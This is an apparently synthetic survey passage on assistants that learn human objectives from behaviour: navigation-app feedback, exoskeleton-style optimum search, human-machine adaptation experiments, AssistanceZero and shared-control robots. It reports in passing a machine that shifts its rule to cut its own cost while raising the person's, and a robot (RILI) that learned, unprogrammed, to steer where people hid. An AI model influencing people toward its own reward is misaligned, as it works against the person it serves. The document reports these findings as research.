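Feedback can also become less informative as the assistant improves. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) illustrates this with a navigation app that advises local drivers. The app has current traffic data, while the drivers know which roads are dangerous. Dangerous roads are often empty because locals avoid them, so an app that relies only on traffic data will recommend them.

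In the model, each driver chooses between road A and road B. The gain from taking A instead of B is

xθ + z.

Here θ stands for what the drivers know about the roads, *x* for how much that knowledge matters on this trip, and *z* for traffic. Every driver knows the same θ, but the app initially knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. The driver and the app both know *x*, but only the app sees *z*. *x* and *z* are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The app sees which road each driver takes, but never learns how the trip went.

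The app only recommends a road, because people want short advice. If it could report *z*, every driver would choose correctly and the app would have nothing to learn. The app keeps an interval of possible values for θ, with midpoint *m* and width *w*, and recommends A whenever xm + z is above zero. Drivers know this rule and the current value of *m*, so they treat the recommendation as evidence about traffic.

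Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app has narrowed θ to between 0.2 and 0.4, so *m* is 0.3, and the true value is 0.38. For a trip with *x* = 1 and *z* = −0.32, road A is better by 0.06. The app estimates 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 and recommends B. From this, the driver can tell only that *z* is below −0.3. Such a *z* averages about −1.0, so the driver expects A to be worse by 0.62 and takes B, even though A is better.

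The driver has lost 0.06, but the advice looks successful to the app. The app has learned nothing, because a driver with any θ in the interval would have done the same.

A driver overrules the app only on trips where local knowledge matters enough to outweigh the news about traffic. In the example, *x* has to be above about 4.6 or below about −4.6, and the app also has to recommend against the road that *m* favours. This is true of about one driver in three million. If the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.5 instead, about one driver in a thousand could give the app useful feedback, so halving the app's uncertainty makes such feedback nearly 3,000 times rarer.

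Komiyama and Noda prove this in general. Once *w* is small enough, the chance that a driver's choice changes the interval is at most e^(−C/w) for some constant C. Halving *w* squares this bound, so a bound of one in a thousand becomes one in a million. When a driver does overrule the app, the interval shrinks by more than half. These choices are the most informative events in the model, but they are rare when the app's advice is good.

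### Why regret is nearly linear

Komiyama and Noda derive the growth of regret in three steps:

- The chance of recommending the wrong road is proportional to the app's error, |θ − m|, and so is the average loss when this happens. The expected loss per driver is therefore proportional to the squared error, which is typically of order w².
- Once *w* has fallen to C/(2 ln T), the chance that a given driver changes the interval is at most e^(−2 ln T), or 1/T². The chance that any of the next *T* drivers changes it is at most 1/T.
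- The interval therefore stays at a width of order 1/ln T. Each driver loses an amount of order 1/(ln T)², and total regret is at least of order T/(ln T)².

The average loss does shrink as *T* grows, but extremely slowly. Going from 10,000 drivers to 100 million only divides it by four.

Learning also stalls when advice is designed purely for the current driver, because once *w* is small, the two-message policy that maximises this driver's expected gain is almost always the same as the ordinary recommendation.

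### A third message

The solution is to let the app report that the roads look about equal. It does this when its estimate, xm + z, is within a small margin of zero. The margin is proportional to *w*. With a margin of w/4, the app in the example reports "about equal" whenever its estimate is between −0.05 and 0.05.

For the same trip, the estimate of −0.02 now produces this message. The driver concludes that *z* is between −0.35 and −0.25, so about −0.30 on average. With θ at 0.38, road A looks better by 0.08, and the driver correctly takes it. A driver with θ below about 0.30 would have taken B, so the app can infer that θ is above that, which halves the interval for θ after one choice. About 4 percent of drivers would get this message, whereas under the old policy only one in three million could have taught the app anything.

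Regret then stops growing, for the following reason. The app sends the third message to a share of drivers proportional to *w*. Each time it does, the interval has at least some fixed chance of shrinking to 5/6 of its width or less. One such reduction therefore takes a number of drivers of order 1/*w*. Each of them loses an amount of order w², so the total cost of the reduction is of order *w*. The costs of successive reductions add up to at most a constant times

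w × (1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + …) = 6w.

The app starts with an interval of width 2, so total regret has a fixed limit however many drivers it serves.

Komiyama and Noda tested the policies in 5,000 simulated runs of 10,000 drivers each. The table includes a two-message policy that first chooses advice to learn as much as possible, then switches to ordinary recommendations.

| Policy | Messages | Growth of regret | Average regret after 10,000 drivers |
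|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the road that looks better | 2 | Nearly in proportion to T | 11.82 |
| Maximise the current driver's expected gain | 2 | Nearly in proportion to T | 12.37 |
| Learn first, then recommend | 2 | At most in proportion to log T | 3.23 |
| Recommend a road or say "about equal" | 3 | Bounded by a constant | 0.127 |

The third message reduced regret by 99 percent compared with ordinary recommendations, mostly through faster learning. At any level of uncertainty, the three-message policy lost between half and two thirds as much per driver as the best two-message advice for that driver.

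The learn-first policy narrows the interval fastest, by an average of 25 percent per driver in its first phase. The three-message policy narrows it by 7.6 percent per driver when *w* is 0.75 and by only 0.7 percent when *w* is 0.075. The three-message policy still ends up with far less regret, because it uses the driver's knowledge only when the roads look nearly equal and a wrong choice adds little regret. The learn-first policy uses every early driver to gain information, including those for whom one road is clearly better. Komiyama and Noda point out that these drivers might stop using the app. The learn-first policy also requires the number of drivers and the distribution of *z* in advance.

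They also warn companies against judging a recommender by how often people follow it. In the example, nearly everyone follows the advice while the app is still wrong about θ, so the rate at which people follow it doesn't reveal the app's mistakes.

### What the third message depends on

The bounded regret depends on drivers who know θ exactly and understand how the app produces its advice, including its current estimate and margin. They must also work out what each message implies about traffic. A driver who hears "about equal" and picks a road out of habit gives the app a false answer. The app may then discard the half of the interval that contains θ, and it cannot restore it. Komiyama and Noda suggest training the app only on drivers it can identify as experts, such as residents who drive often, and using what it learns to advise visitors.

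The size of the problem also depends on how trips vary. The normal distribution makes very large values of *x* extremely rare. If trips where local knowledge matters overwhelmingly were more common, drivers would override the app more often, and learning might not stall. The model also has a single unknown number and a payoff linear in that number. Komiyama and Noda expect their conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it.

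Each driver appears only once, so nobody has a reason to take a worse road today to get better advice tomorrow, but someone who uses the same assistant every day does. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies repeated interactions with one strategic person whose beliefs the assistant doesn't know. Its algorithms withstand the person's attempts to manipulate the learning, and average regret falls as (log T)²/T. This regret measures the loss to whoever designs the information, not to the person who receives it.

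## Finding the optimum from the person's responses without inferring the objective

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that helps its wearer walk. The wearer adjusts their gait to save energy, and the motors should help, but the exoskeleton's sensors record movement, not effort. Many of the methods described so far would infer the wearer's objective from their movements and then work out the best assistance. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) skip the inference in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*. Their assistant searches only for the best pair of actions, one for the person and one for itself, and never learns how good any other pair would be.

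They point out that inferring an objective from behaviour can take a lot of computation, be sensitive to small changes in the data, or fail to single out one objective because many fit the data. An assistant that needs only the optimum doesn't have to choose between objectives that have the same optimum. But what it learns doesn't carry over to new conditions. If the wearer starts to climb a hill, the best assistance may change, and the assistant has no estimate of θ from which to calculate the new optimum.

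In their game, the person chooses an action *h* and the assistant chooses an action *m*. Both try to minimise the same cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The person knows the cost of every pair of actions. The assistant sees only the actions and has no prior over objectives.

### Letting the person search along a line

The assistant keeps an estimate of the best pair, written (ĥ, m̂), and follows a rule that reacts to the person:

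m = L(h − ĥ) + m̂.

The slope *L* sets how strongly the assistant reacts to the person. If *L* is 0, the assistant stays at m̂ whatever the person does. If *L* is 1, the assistant moves one unit away from m̂ for every unit the person moves away from ĥ. The person then controls both actions, but only along a line through the current estimate. Where the person settles on that line shows the assistant which direction lowers the cost.

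When each player has one number to choose, an iteration takes two trials:

1. The assistant uses slope *L* and records the action h′ at which the person settles.
2. It changes the slope to *L* + Δ, waits for the person to settle again, and records its own resulting action, m″.
3. It sets the new ĥ to h′ and the new m̂ to m̂ + α(m″ − m̂), where α is a step size.

Isa and colleagues set *L* to 0, and Δ and α to 1. Their cost was h²/2 + m²/2, which is lowest when both actions are 0. Suppose the assistant starts with ĥ = −0.2 and m̂ = 0.6. In the first trial its action is fixed, so the person can reduce only h²/2 and chooses 0. In the second trial the rule is m = h + 0.8. The person minimises h²/2 + (h + 0.8)²/2 by choosing −0.4, which brings the assistant's action to 0.4. The new estimates are ĥ = 0 and m̂ = 0.4. In the next iteration the rule becomes m = h + 0.4, the person chooses −0.2, and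 m̂ falls to 0.2. It halves again in each later iteration.

In general, the person's best response in the second trial is (ĥ − m̂)/2, which makes the new m̂ equal to (m̂ − ĥ)/2. The estimate of the person's action is therefore correct after one iteration, and the error in the assistant's action halves in every iteration after that. How much the first iteration improves m̂ depends on the starting error in ĥ. If ĥ and m̂ start out equal, the line passes through the optimum and the assistant finds it in the first iteration. If they are equal and opposite, the first iteration doesn't improve m̂. Over ten iterations, the last nine reduce the error in the assistant's action by a factor of 512.

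### A person who responds only part of the way

The halving depends on a person who goes all the way to the best response. Suppose that in the second trial they move only a fraction β of the way there from ĥ, which is already 0. Their action is then −βm̂/2, and the update becomes

new m̂ = (1 − αβ/2) × m̂.

With α at 1, the error falls below 1 percent of its current size in seven iterations if the person responds fully (β = 1). It takes 17 iterations if they go halfway (β = 0.5) and 90 if they go a tenth of the way (β = 0.1). If β is 0, the factor is 1 and the assistant learns nothing.

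A larger step size can compensate for a sluggish person, but only if the assistant knows how sluggish they are. When β is one half, setting α to 4 removes the whole error in one iteration. When the person responds fully, the same α multiplies the error by −1 at each iteration, so the estimate jumps back and forth across the optimum forever.

People may also fail to respond because they don't realize that their movements change what the assistant does. For this cost, the best *h* against any fixed *m* is 0. Someone who chooses the best action for the assistant's current position will therefore keep returning to 0, even in the second trial, so their β is 0. They help the assistant only if they notice their effect on it.

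Someone who understands the algorithm can speed it up by overshooting. When m̂ is 0.4, the best response has a cost of 0.04 and leaves an error of 0.2. Going further, to −0.3, raises the cost to 0.05 but leaves an error of 0.1, which lowers the cost of later trials. If the person weighs all later trials equally and answers the fixed-action trials as before, the best plan reduces the error to about 27 percent of its previous value in each iteration, instead of 50 percent. The algorithm also works without this form of teaching.

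### How people respond to a machine that reacts

The idea that people find their best response to a reacting machine comes from earlier experiments by the same research group. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on their action and a machine's hidden action. The machine's cost was different from the person's but not completely opposed to it.

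In the first experiment, the machine moved its action towards the person's, and Chasnov and colleagues varied only how fast it did this. At the slowest setting the machine didn't move, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting it copied the person immediately, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one player leads and allows for the other's best reply. Calculated from the cost functions, the person's cost is 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, so people did much better with the faster machine.

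If participants had only followed the slope of their own cost function with the machine's action held fixed, changing the machine's speed could not have moved the point where person and machine settled. They must have been responding to what happened after the machine reacted, as Isa and colleagues' algorithm requires.

In the second experiment, the machine measured this response directly. It played the same rule in two trials, adding a constant in one, and compared how far each player's action moved between trials. When the machine copies the person, for example, an optimal person should move by −0.2 for every unit the machine's action moves. The measured responses did not differ significantly from the predictions in any of ten iterations. With 20 participants, though, a test can miss moderate differences, so this is weaker evidence than showing that the responses matched the predictions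 within a stated margin.

In the third experiment, the machine used the same kind of reactive rule to reduce its own costs. It tried two slopes, compared its costs under each and adjusted the slope accordingly. Over ten iterations, play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. The table gives the costs at the predicted outcomes, calculated from the two cost functions.

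| What the machine does | Predicted actions (person, machine) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its action fixed | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person at once | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Responds to its estimate of how the person reacts | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its slope to lower its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the last row, people still chose their best action under every rule the machine played, but their cost was 20 percent higher than when the machine copied them. Whether a person benefits from responding well depends on how the machine uses the response. Isa and colleagues' assistant moves its estimate towards the point the person chose, while this machine changed its rule to lower its own cost.

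### The effect of relative speed

When both players do follow the slopes of their own costs, unequal learning rates can change how fast they converge and from which starting points they reach a given equilibrium, as Chasnov (2024) shows in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*. With the costs from the experiments above, if the machine adapts ten times more slowly than the person, the pair eventually takes about 6.6 times as long to halve its distance from the Nash equilibrium as it does when both are equally fast. A machine ten times faster than the person shortens the time by only about a third, because the person's speed then becomes the limit.

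The machine's speed also changes where play ends with real participants, as does the information on the screen. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment with up to two controls for each player and 30 people in each version. One display showed a circle whose size represented the person's current cost. Again, a faster machine moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium and lowered their costs.

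Another group of 30 saw a small map of the costs around their cursor. Their actions shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed their costs rose. The map showed what each nearby action would cost if the machine stayed where it was. That was roughly accurate with a slow machine, but with a fast one the costs changed as soon as the person moved. The researchers suggest that people then relied more on the cost at the cursor itself.

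The effect of speed also appeared with a simulated person in a much larger game, where the person had 64 controls and the machine had 128. The simulated person tested an action slightly to either side of its current one, let the machine react for ten steps, and moved in the direction with the lower cost. If the machine barely reacts in those ten steps, the test measures the cost against a nearly fixed opponent.

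With the cost h²/2 + m²/2, a person who followed a map like this would always go back to 0, and an assistant that learns from their responses would be left with a β of 0. Isa and colleagues' 2025 algorithm avoids this problem by changing the assistant's action and its estimate at different speeds. The action reacts to the person immediately, so they can feel the effect of moving. The assistant's estimate stays fixed throughout a trial, so the person has time to find the best point on the line.

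### Tests with a cost on the screen

In 2025, Isa and colleagues tested the algorithm with 140 people recruited online. As before, participants moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible, and its radius was the cost. To prevent people from memorising the position of the best action, the program placed it away from the centre of the screen and sometimes mirrored the controls. Each participant played ten iterations, and the assistant used the average actions from the last five seconds of each trial.

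The scalar game had 80 participants, ten for each of eight starting estimates spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.65. The three larger games had 20 participants each, with random starting estimates. In these games, the assistant needs a separate trial for each pairing of one of the person's controls with one of its own, plus one trial with the slope at zero. The last column gives the update rule's prediction for a person who always responds perfectly.

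| Controls (person, assistant) | Participants | Trials per iteration | Time for ten iterations | Error in m̂ left after each iteration from the second on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 80 | 2 of 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 | 20 | 3 of 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 1/2 |
| 2, 1 | 20 | 3 of 25 seconds | 13 minutes | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 20 | 5 of 25 seconds | 21 minutes | 0 |

The assistant's estimate converged on the optimum in all four games, and the cost fell as it did. In the scalar game, the median estimates closely followed the simulated ones from all eight starting points, which suggests that most participants had a β close to 1.

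The zeros in the table occur only because of the particular settings. When the person has two controls, two trials each remove half of the error, and the assistant adds the two changes together, which removes all of it. With *d* controls, each iteration multiplies the error by 1 − αd/2. At α = 1, four controls would make the estimate jump back and forth without improving, and five would make the error grow. A larger system would therefore need a smaller step size as well as more trials. With ten controls on each side, one iteration would take 101 trials.

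The main limitation, which Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that they prescribed the cost, which they did to remove any doubt about what participants were trying to minimise. Participants could therefore see even small differences in their objective on the screen at every moment, and had nothing else to care about. Outside the laboratory, a person may have only a vague sense of whether one setting is better than another, and may take much longer to settle. If a wearer needed ten minutes to adapt to each setting of an exoskeleton with a single control, ten iterations would take more than three hours.

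The sample also favoured people who respond well. At the beginning, middle and end of each session, participants had to find the best action in a test trial to within an eighth of the screen. Anyone who failed five times was removed. This sensibly excludes people who aren't paying attention, but it also excludes some people the assistant would learn from slowly.

Isa and colleagues propose testing the algorithm next on assisted walking. People are known to reduce the energy they spend on walking, and researchers can measure this energy from a person's breathing. They could compare the algorithm with existing methods that use those measurements to adjust an exoskeleton.

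### A proven rate

The 2025 paper does not prove that the algorithm converges or establish how fast. The algorithm fails to converge for some smooth, bowl-shaped costs. One example is h²/2 − 0.9hm + 0.41m², which is also lowest at (0, 0). If the assistant starts at (0, 1), the person chooses 0.9 in the first trial. In the second, they follow the line to (4, 5), where the cost is 0.25, compared with 0.41 at the starting estimate. The assistant then combines the 0.9 from the first trial with the 5 from the second, which gives (0.9, 5), where the cost is 6.6. The estimate gets worse with each iteration.

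Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, prove convergence for a version that avoids this mismatch. Time is divided into epochs, and Isa (2026), in a poster with the same title, describes what happens in each one:

1. The assistant draws a slope *L* at random from a fixed list.
2. It commits to the rule m = m_old + νL(h − h_old), where (h_old, m_old) is the pair of actions from the end of the last epoch and ν is the response gain.
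3. The person adapts for *T* steps while the rule stays the same.
4. The pair of actions they reach becomes the starting point for the next epoch.

Both actions now come from the same trial, so the cost falls whenever the person improves their own position. In the example, the assistant would continue from (4, 5), where the cost is 0.25. The person can also adapt gradually rather than jump straight to the best response, using any method that comes close to the best point on the line within *T* steps.

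The first of the theorem's three assumptions is that the cost has a Lipschitz gradient, meaning its slope changes by at most a constant ℓ times the distance moved. This rules out jumps and sharp corners, so a short enough step downhill always lowers the cost.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the slope to be steep wherever the cost is far above its minimum. If *f* is the cost, f* its lowest value and ∇f its slope in all directions together, then

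½ ‖∇f‖² ≥ μ (f − f*)

for some constant μ above zero. A cost like this has no false bottoms where a person could get stuck, because the ground is level only at the true minimum. It need not be bowl-shaped, and several pairs of actions can be equally good.

The third assumption, subspace alignment, is that the assistant's list of slopes includes some that give lines along which the objective decreases. The person searches along the lines the assistant allows, and has no reason to move on a line where the objective stays level.

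Under these assumptions, if the person adapts without random errors, the expected cost after *k* epochs satisfies

E[f_k] − f* ≤ ρᵏ (f₀ − f*),

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is called linear convergence, and it means that the remaining excess shrinks by at least a fixed factor per epoch on average. If the person's adaptation is noisy, the bound has an extra term, ε∞, that doesn't shrink with more epochs.

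A standard argument shows how conditions like these can produce a fixed factor. Suppose the person always finds the best point on the line. If the gradient is Lipschitz, this lowers the cost by at least the squared slope along the line divided by 2ℓ. If the squared slope along a randomly chosen line is on average at least a share *s* of the squared length of the gradient, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition implies that each epoch removes on average at least a share sμ/ℓ of the excess, so ρ can be 1 − sμ/ℓ.

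For the cost h²/2 + m²/2, μ and ℓ are both 1. If the gain is 1 and the assistant chooses between slopes of +1 and −1 at random, *s* is one half, so the expected cost halves with each epoch and drops below 1 percent after seven. If the assistant instead has 20 controls, each with a random sign and the same kind of cost, one line covers only one of 21 independent directions. The expected cost then falls by 1/21 per epoch and takes 95 epochs to drop below 1 percent. Learning can also be slower when the cost is uneven. If the cost curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, μ/ℓ is 0.01, and with *s* at one half the bound takes 919 epochs to drop below 1 percent.

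The assistant's designer can adjust the gain and the length of an epoch. According to Isa, a small gain makes progress slow, while a large one amplifies noise and raises the floor. With the simple cost, if the person's own action is already right, an epoch removes a share ν²/(1 + ν²) of the cost. That share is 1 percent for a gain of 0.1, 50 percent for a gain of 1 and 90 percent for a gain of 3. But the assistant also multiplies the person's errors, so missing the best point on the line by a given amount adds five times as much cost with a gain of 3 as with a gain of 1.

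Longer epochs bring the person closer to the best point on each line, so the assistant needs fewer of them, but each one can also be noisier. The rate is measured in epochs, not single actions, so an assistant that doubles the epoch length *T* to save a tenth of the epochs takes longer overall.

When the person makes no random errors, total expected regret is at most (f₀ − f*)/(1 − ρ) however long the game lasts, counting only the cost at the end of each epoch. No such limit on exact regret is possible in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, where preferences can change every round. If the person does make random errors, the bound on average regret can't fall below ε∞, so it no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

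The 2026 experiment with people has the same design as the previous year's scalar game, with 80 participants and ten at each starting point. Isa and colleagues also tested the algorithm on cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. A reinforcement learning agent that had access to the cost shared the task with a helper program that observed only the agent's actions. Isa and colleagues report consistent convergence in both settings. The cart-pole test shows that the method can work with a partner that learns by trial and error, but like the experiments with people, it used an objective the researchers had chosen.

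## Experiments with people and assistants that adapt to each other

In the cost-minimisation experiments, the assistant had to learn at most two numbers. An assistant that helps someone build a house or steer a robot arm has much more to learn, and the person can adapt to it in more ways. Researchers have tested such assistants in building and cooking games, on robots and in conversation. Most of these studies report totals at the end of a task, and only a few show how quickly either side learned.

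### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses an assistance game based on Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with cubes. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the person sees the blueprint. At each step, both can move, place a block or break one. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the building and loses one for each wrong change. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals by the researchers' count.

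If all these houses were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,329 bits. A choice among the game's roughly 20,000 actions conveys at most 14.3 bits, so the person would need more than 90 actions. A simulated person building alone places or breaks about 200 blocks, so an assistant that waited until it knew the whole design would start late. But real houses have regular walls and roofs, which make them easier to predict, and an assistant can do some jobs with little information, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined.

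PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but not to help build one when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The best of many versions built 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from choosing what to do. It uses a neural network with a memory of the current game and four outputs:

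- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- a first estimate of which actions are worth trying;
- the total reward it expects from here on.

A planner then simulates sequences of moves. At each step, it picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities, and averages the reward over the houses that are possible according to the network. The assistant favours the actions the planner tried most often. Training uses the real house and the person's real actions to correct the network's predictions after each batch of games.

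Under this scoring rule, the assistant can help long before it is certain. If it is 70 percent sure that a position needs a wooden block, placing one earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Ignoring anything it might learn from the move, it should build wherever it is more than 50 percent sure.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero on 1,000 houses it had not seen in training, with a program playing the person. The program alone finished 70.8 percent of the house with 200 building actions. Together, the program and the assistant finished 79.8 percent. The program took 158 actions, and the assistant built 27 percent of the house. When they removed the network's memory, the assistant's contribution fell to about zero. It could still see the current building, so its help seems to have come from what it learned during the game.

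### Which person the assistant trained with

The assistant needs a simulated partner to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping, and built eight models of human players. Two maximised reward and finished at least 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. Three imitated the recordings and finished only 13 to 18 percent, because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with planning and finished 40 to 44 percent. When the researchers tested every assistant with every human model, those trained with the combined models did best and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst.

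The recordings contain a little evidence that people build differently when they have help. A model trained on people building alone predicted solo actions better than actions with a helper (a prediction loss of 2.11 against 2.15, where lower is better). A model trained on games with a helper predicted actions with a helper better (2.06 against 2.13 for solo actions). These differences are small, and each model was trained on only nine games.

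For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combined model of the human. This model needed 245 actions when working alone, 179 with AssistanceZero, and 241 with an assistant that had learned by imitating builders and then an expert helper, much as companies train chatbots.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human helper. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would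 break the others.

People who build the same house five times are likely to get faster, so Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions to keep practice from favouring one assistant. This makes the comparison fair but averages out the change in the participants. Each participant also played only one game with each assistant, so the study cannot show whether people get better at using AssistanceZero.

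The assistant allows for some adaptation within a game. Its human model has a memory and was trained partly on data from five people who had a helper, so it can react to help roughly as they did. But the human model does not change while the assistant trains, and the training does not prepare the assistant for a person who is gradually learning how it behaves. The assistant also starts every house with an empty memory, so someone who corrected the height of a wall yesterday may have to make the same correction again today.

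### People who learn how a robot helps

Research on robots had already shown that people learn how an assistant behaves. In shared control, a person steers while an algorithm guesses their target and adds its own command. If the person's command is *u* and the algorithm's is *a*, the robot carries out

γu + (1 − γ)a,

where γ sets how much control the person keeps. The algorithm usually guesses the target by assuming that people steer as they would without help.

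In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption with 24 people. Participants used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into bubbles on a screen, for one minute each with γ at 1, 0.5 and 0. With more help, they popped more bubbles and changed direction less. With γ at 0.5, many aimed roughly at a cluster and left the fine steering to the algorithm.

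At γ = 0, the keys affected only the algorithm's guess about which bubble the person wanted. Ten of the 24 people described pressing keys at random in that condition, which gives the algorithm no information about their target. Wrong guesses did not lower the scores because every bubble was worth the same. In a task with only one right target, the assistant would have no way to find it if people steered like this.

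Their second study used a robot arm in a public walkway. Thirty passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets, while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards three points where there was no cup. Each person had two sets of four attempts, and the second set was easier or harder depending on how they did in the first. Aronson and Short compared the first two attempts in each set with the last two. Their counts give 60 successes in the 120 earlier attempts and 69 in the 120 later ones. The cups were not on the algorithm's list of possible targets, so this improvement must have come from the participants. The result probably understates how fast people learn, because many had watched others play first, and those in the easier condition succeeded 95 percent of the time, so they had little room to improve.

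Some participants first moved the arm around to see how it would respond. An algorithm that treats every movement as a step towards a target would misinterpret these movements.

### A robot that predicts whether the person will switch

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that estimated how willing a person was to adapt. People used a joystick to make the arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the other one as the better choice. The robot's program included which bottle was better, but not whether the person would accept the robot's lead.

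The robot's model of the person has one main parameter, the adaptability α, which is the probability that a person who sees the robot heading for a different goal will switch to it. The robot considers five values from 0 to 1. If it starts with all five equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. Each time the person clearly insists on their own bottle, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α. The estimate falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two.

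The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points. About three such steps cancel the gain, so the robot should insist only if the person is likely to switch soon.

The 51 participants made three attempts each. One group used this adaptive robot, another used an obedient robot that always served the person's apparent goal, and the third used one that always went for the better bottle. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 steered to the better bottle at least once and nine did so on the last attempt, so at least three went back to their original choice. Only two of the 17 people with the obedient robot ever changed their choice. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went for the better bottle, and trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly.

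Simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues show that a delay in estimating α can change the outcome. A simulated person who never adapted sometimes ended up with the robot's choice because they had begun by moving straight ahead, which fitted both goals. By the time the robot identified them as stubborn, it was already close to the better bottle and kept going. The study did not measure how quickly the robot's estimate of α improved.

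The researchers in this study decided what counted as better, so a person who switched was correcting a mistake about the task. If the person had wanted the first bottle for a reason missing from the robot's model, the same switch would have left them worse off, and the robot would still have recorded it as successful cooperation.

### Learning the rule behind the changes

People can change in many ways besides accepting a robot's plan. Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, give each person a strategy *z* for the current interaction, and a rule *f* for updating it:

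next z = f(z, what just happened).

The robot sees only its own positions, actions and rewards. The RILI method compresses the robot's recent experience into a guess about the person's current strategy and rule, and chooses actions that should lead to high rewards in later interactions too. LILI, an earlier method used for comparison, assumes everyone follows the same rule.

In the first experiment, 22 people played tag against a virtual robot by choosing hiding places on a circle. Each method learned from scratch over 15,000 rounds, about 680 per person, and nobody told the robot when a new player took over. RILI caught people 37 percent more often than LILI. It also changed where people hid. The robot scored more when they hid in the upper half of the circle, near its starting point, and in the last 1,000 rounds they hid there significantly more often with RILI. Parekh and Losey had not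 programmed this influence as a goal.

The paper plots the robot's distance from the player over all 15,000 rounds. This is one of the few learning curves from experiments with people, but it combines learning the game with adjusting to each new player, and the players were opponents who wanted the robot to fail.

The second experiment is closer to assistance. The robot had to pick the same colour of block as the person, out of five colours, without seeing the person's choice. It had already practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners who followed three different rules. Eleven men then played 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched ten of them more often than LILI did. LILI chose the middle block 87 percent of the time, although people chose it only 34 percent of the time. The middle block is the safe choice for a robot that cannot predict its partner. Parekh and Losey asked participants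 to keep to one pattern throughout, so the robot had to recognise a person's rule but not handle changes to it.

Experiments of this kind rarely last long. According to *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), most tests of navigation aids still last only a few hours. That study observed blind participants using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, to see how much they left to the robot when other people were involved.

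### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Overcooked is a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they serve. Both know the reward, so neither has to infer an objective, but they still have to learn each other's habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the game to test self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself.

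Programs trained through self-play had beaten experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the program, but when players share a reward, a partner's mistake hurts both. In one example, an agent that expects a perfect partner aims for 8 points but gets 1 when the partner chooses differently.

One experiment with a cooking game compared two agents trained by self-play, with copies or variants of themselves, and a third trained with a human model that imitated about eight recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. Over games of 400 steps, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better self-play agent in the other two. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in only one direction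 and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The differences were smaller with people than in simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by keeping out of a corner that an agent always walked through with its soup. If so, the self-play agents' scores partly reflect learning that only the person did. The better agent could not take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because its human model never adapts. The study measured reward per game, so it does not show how quickly people learned.

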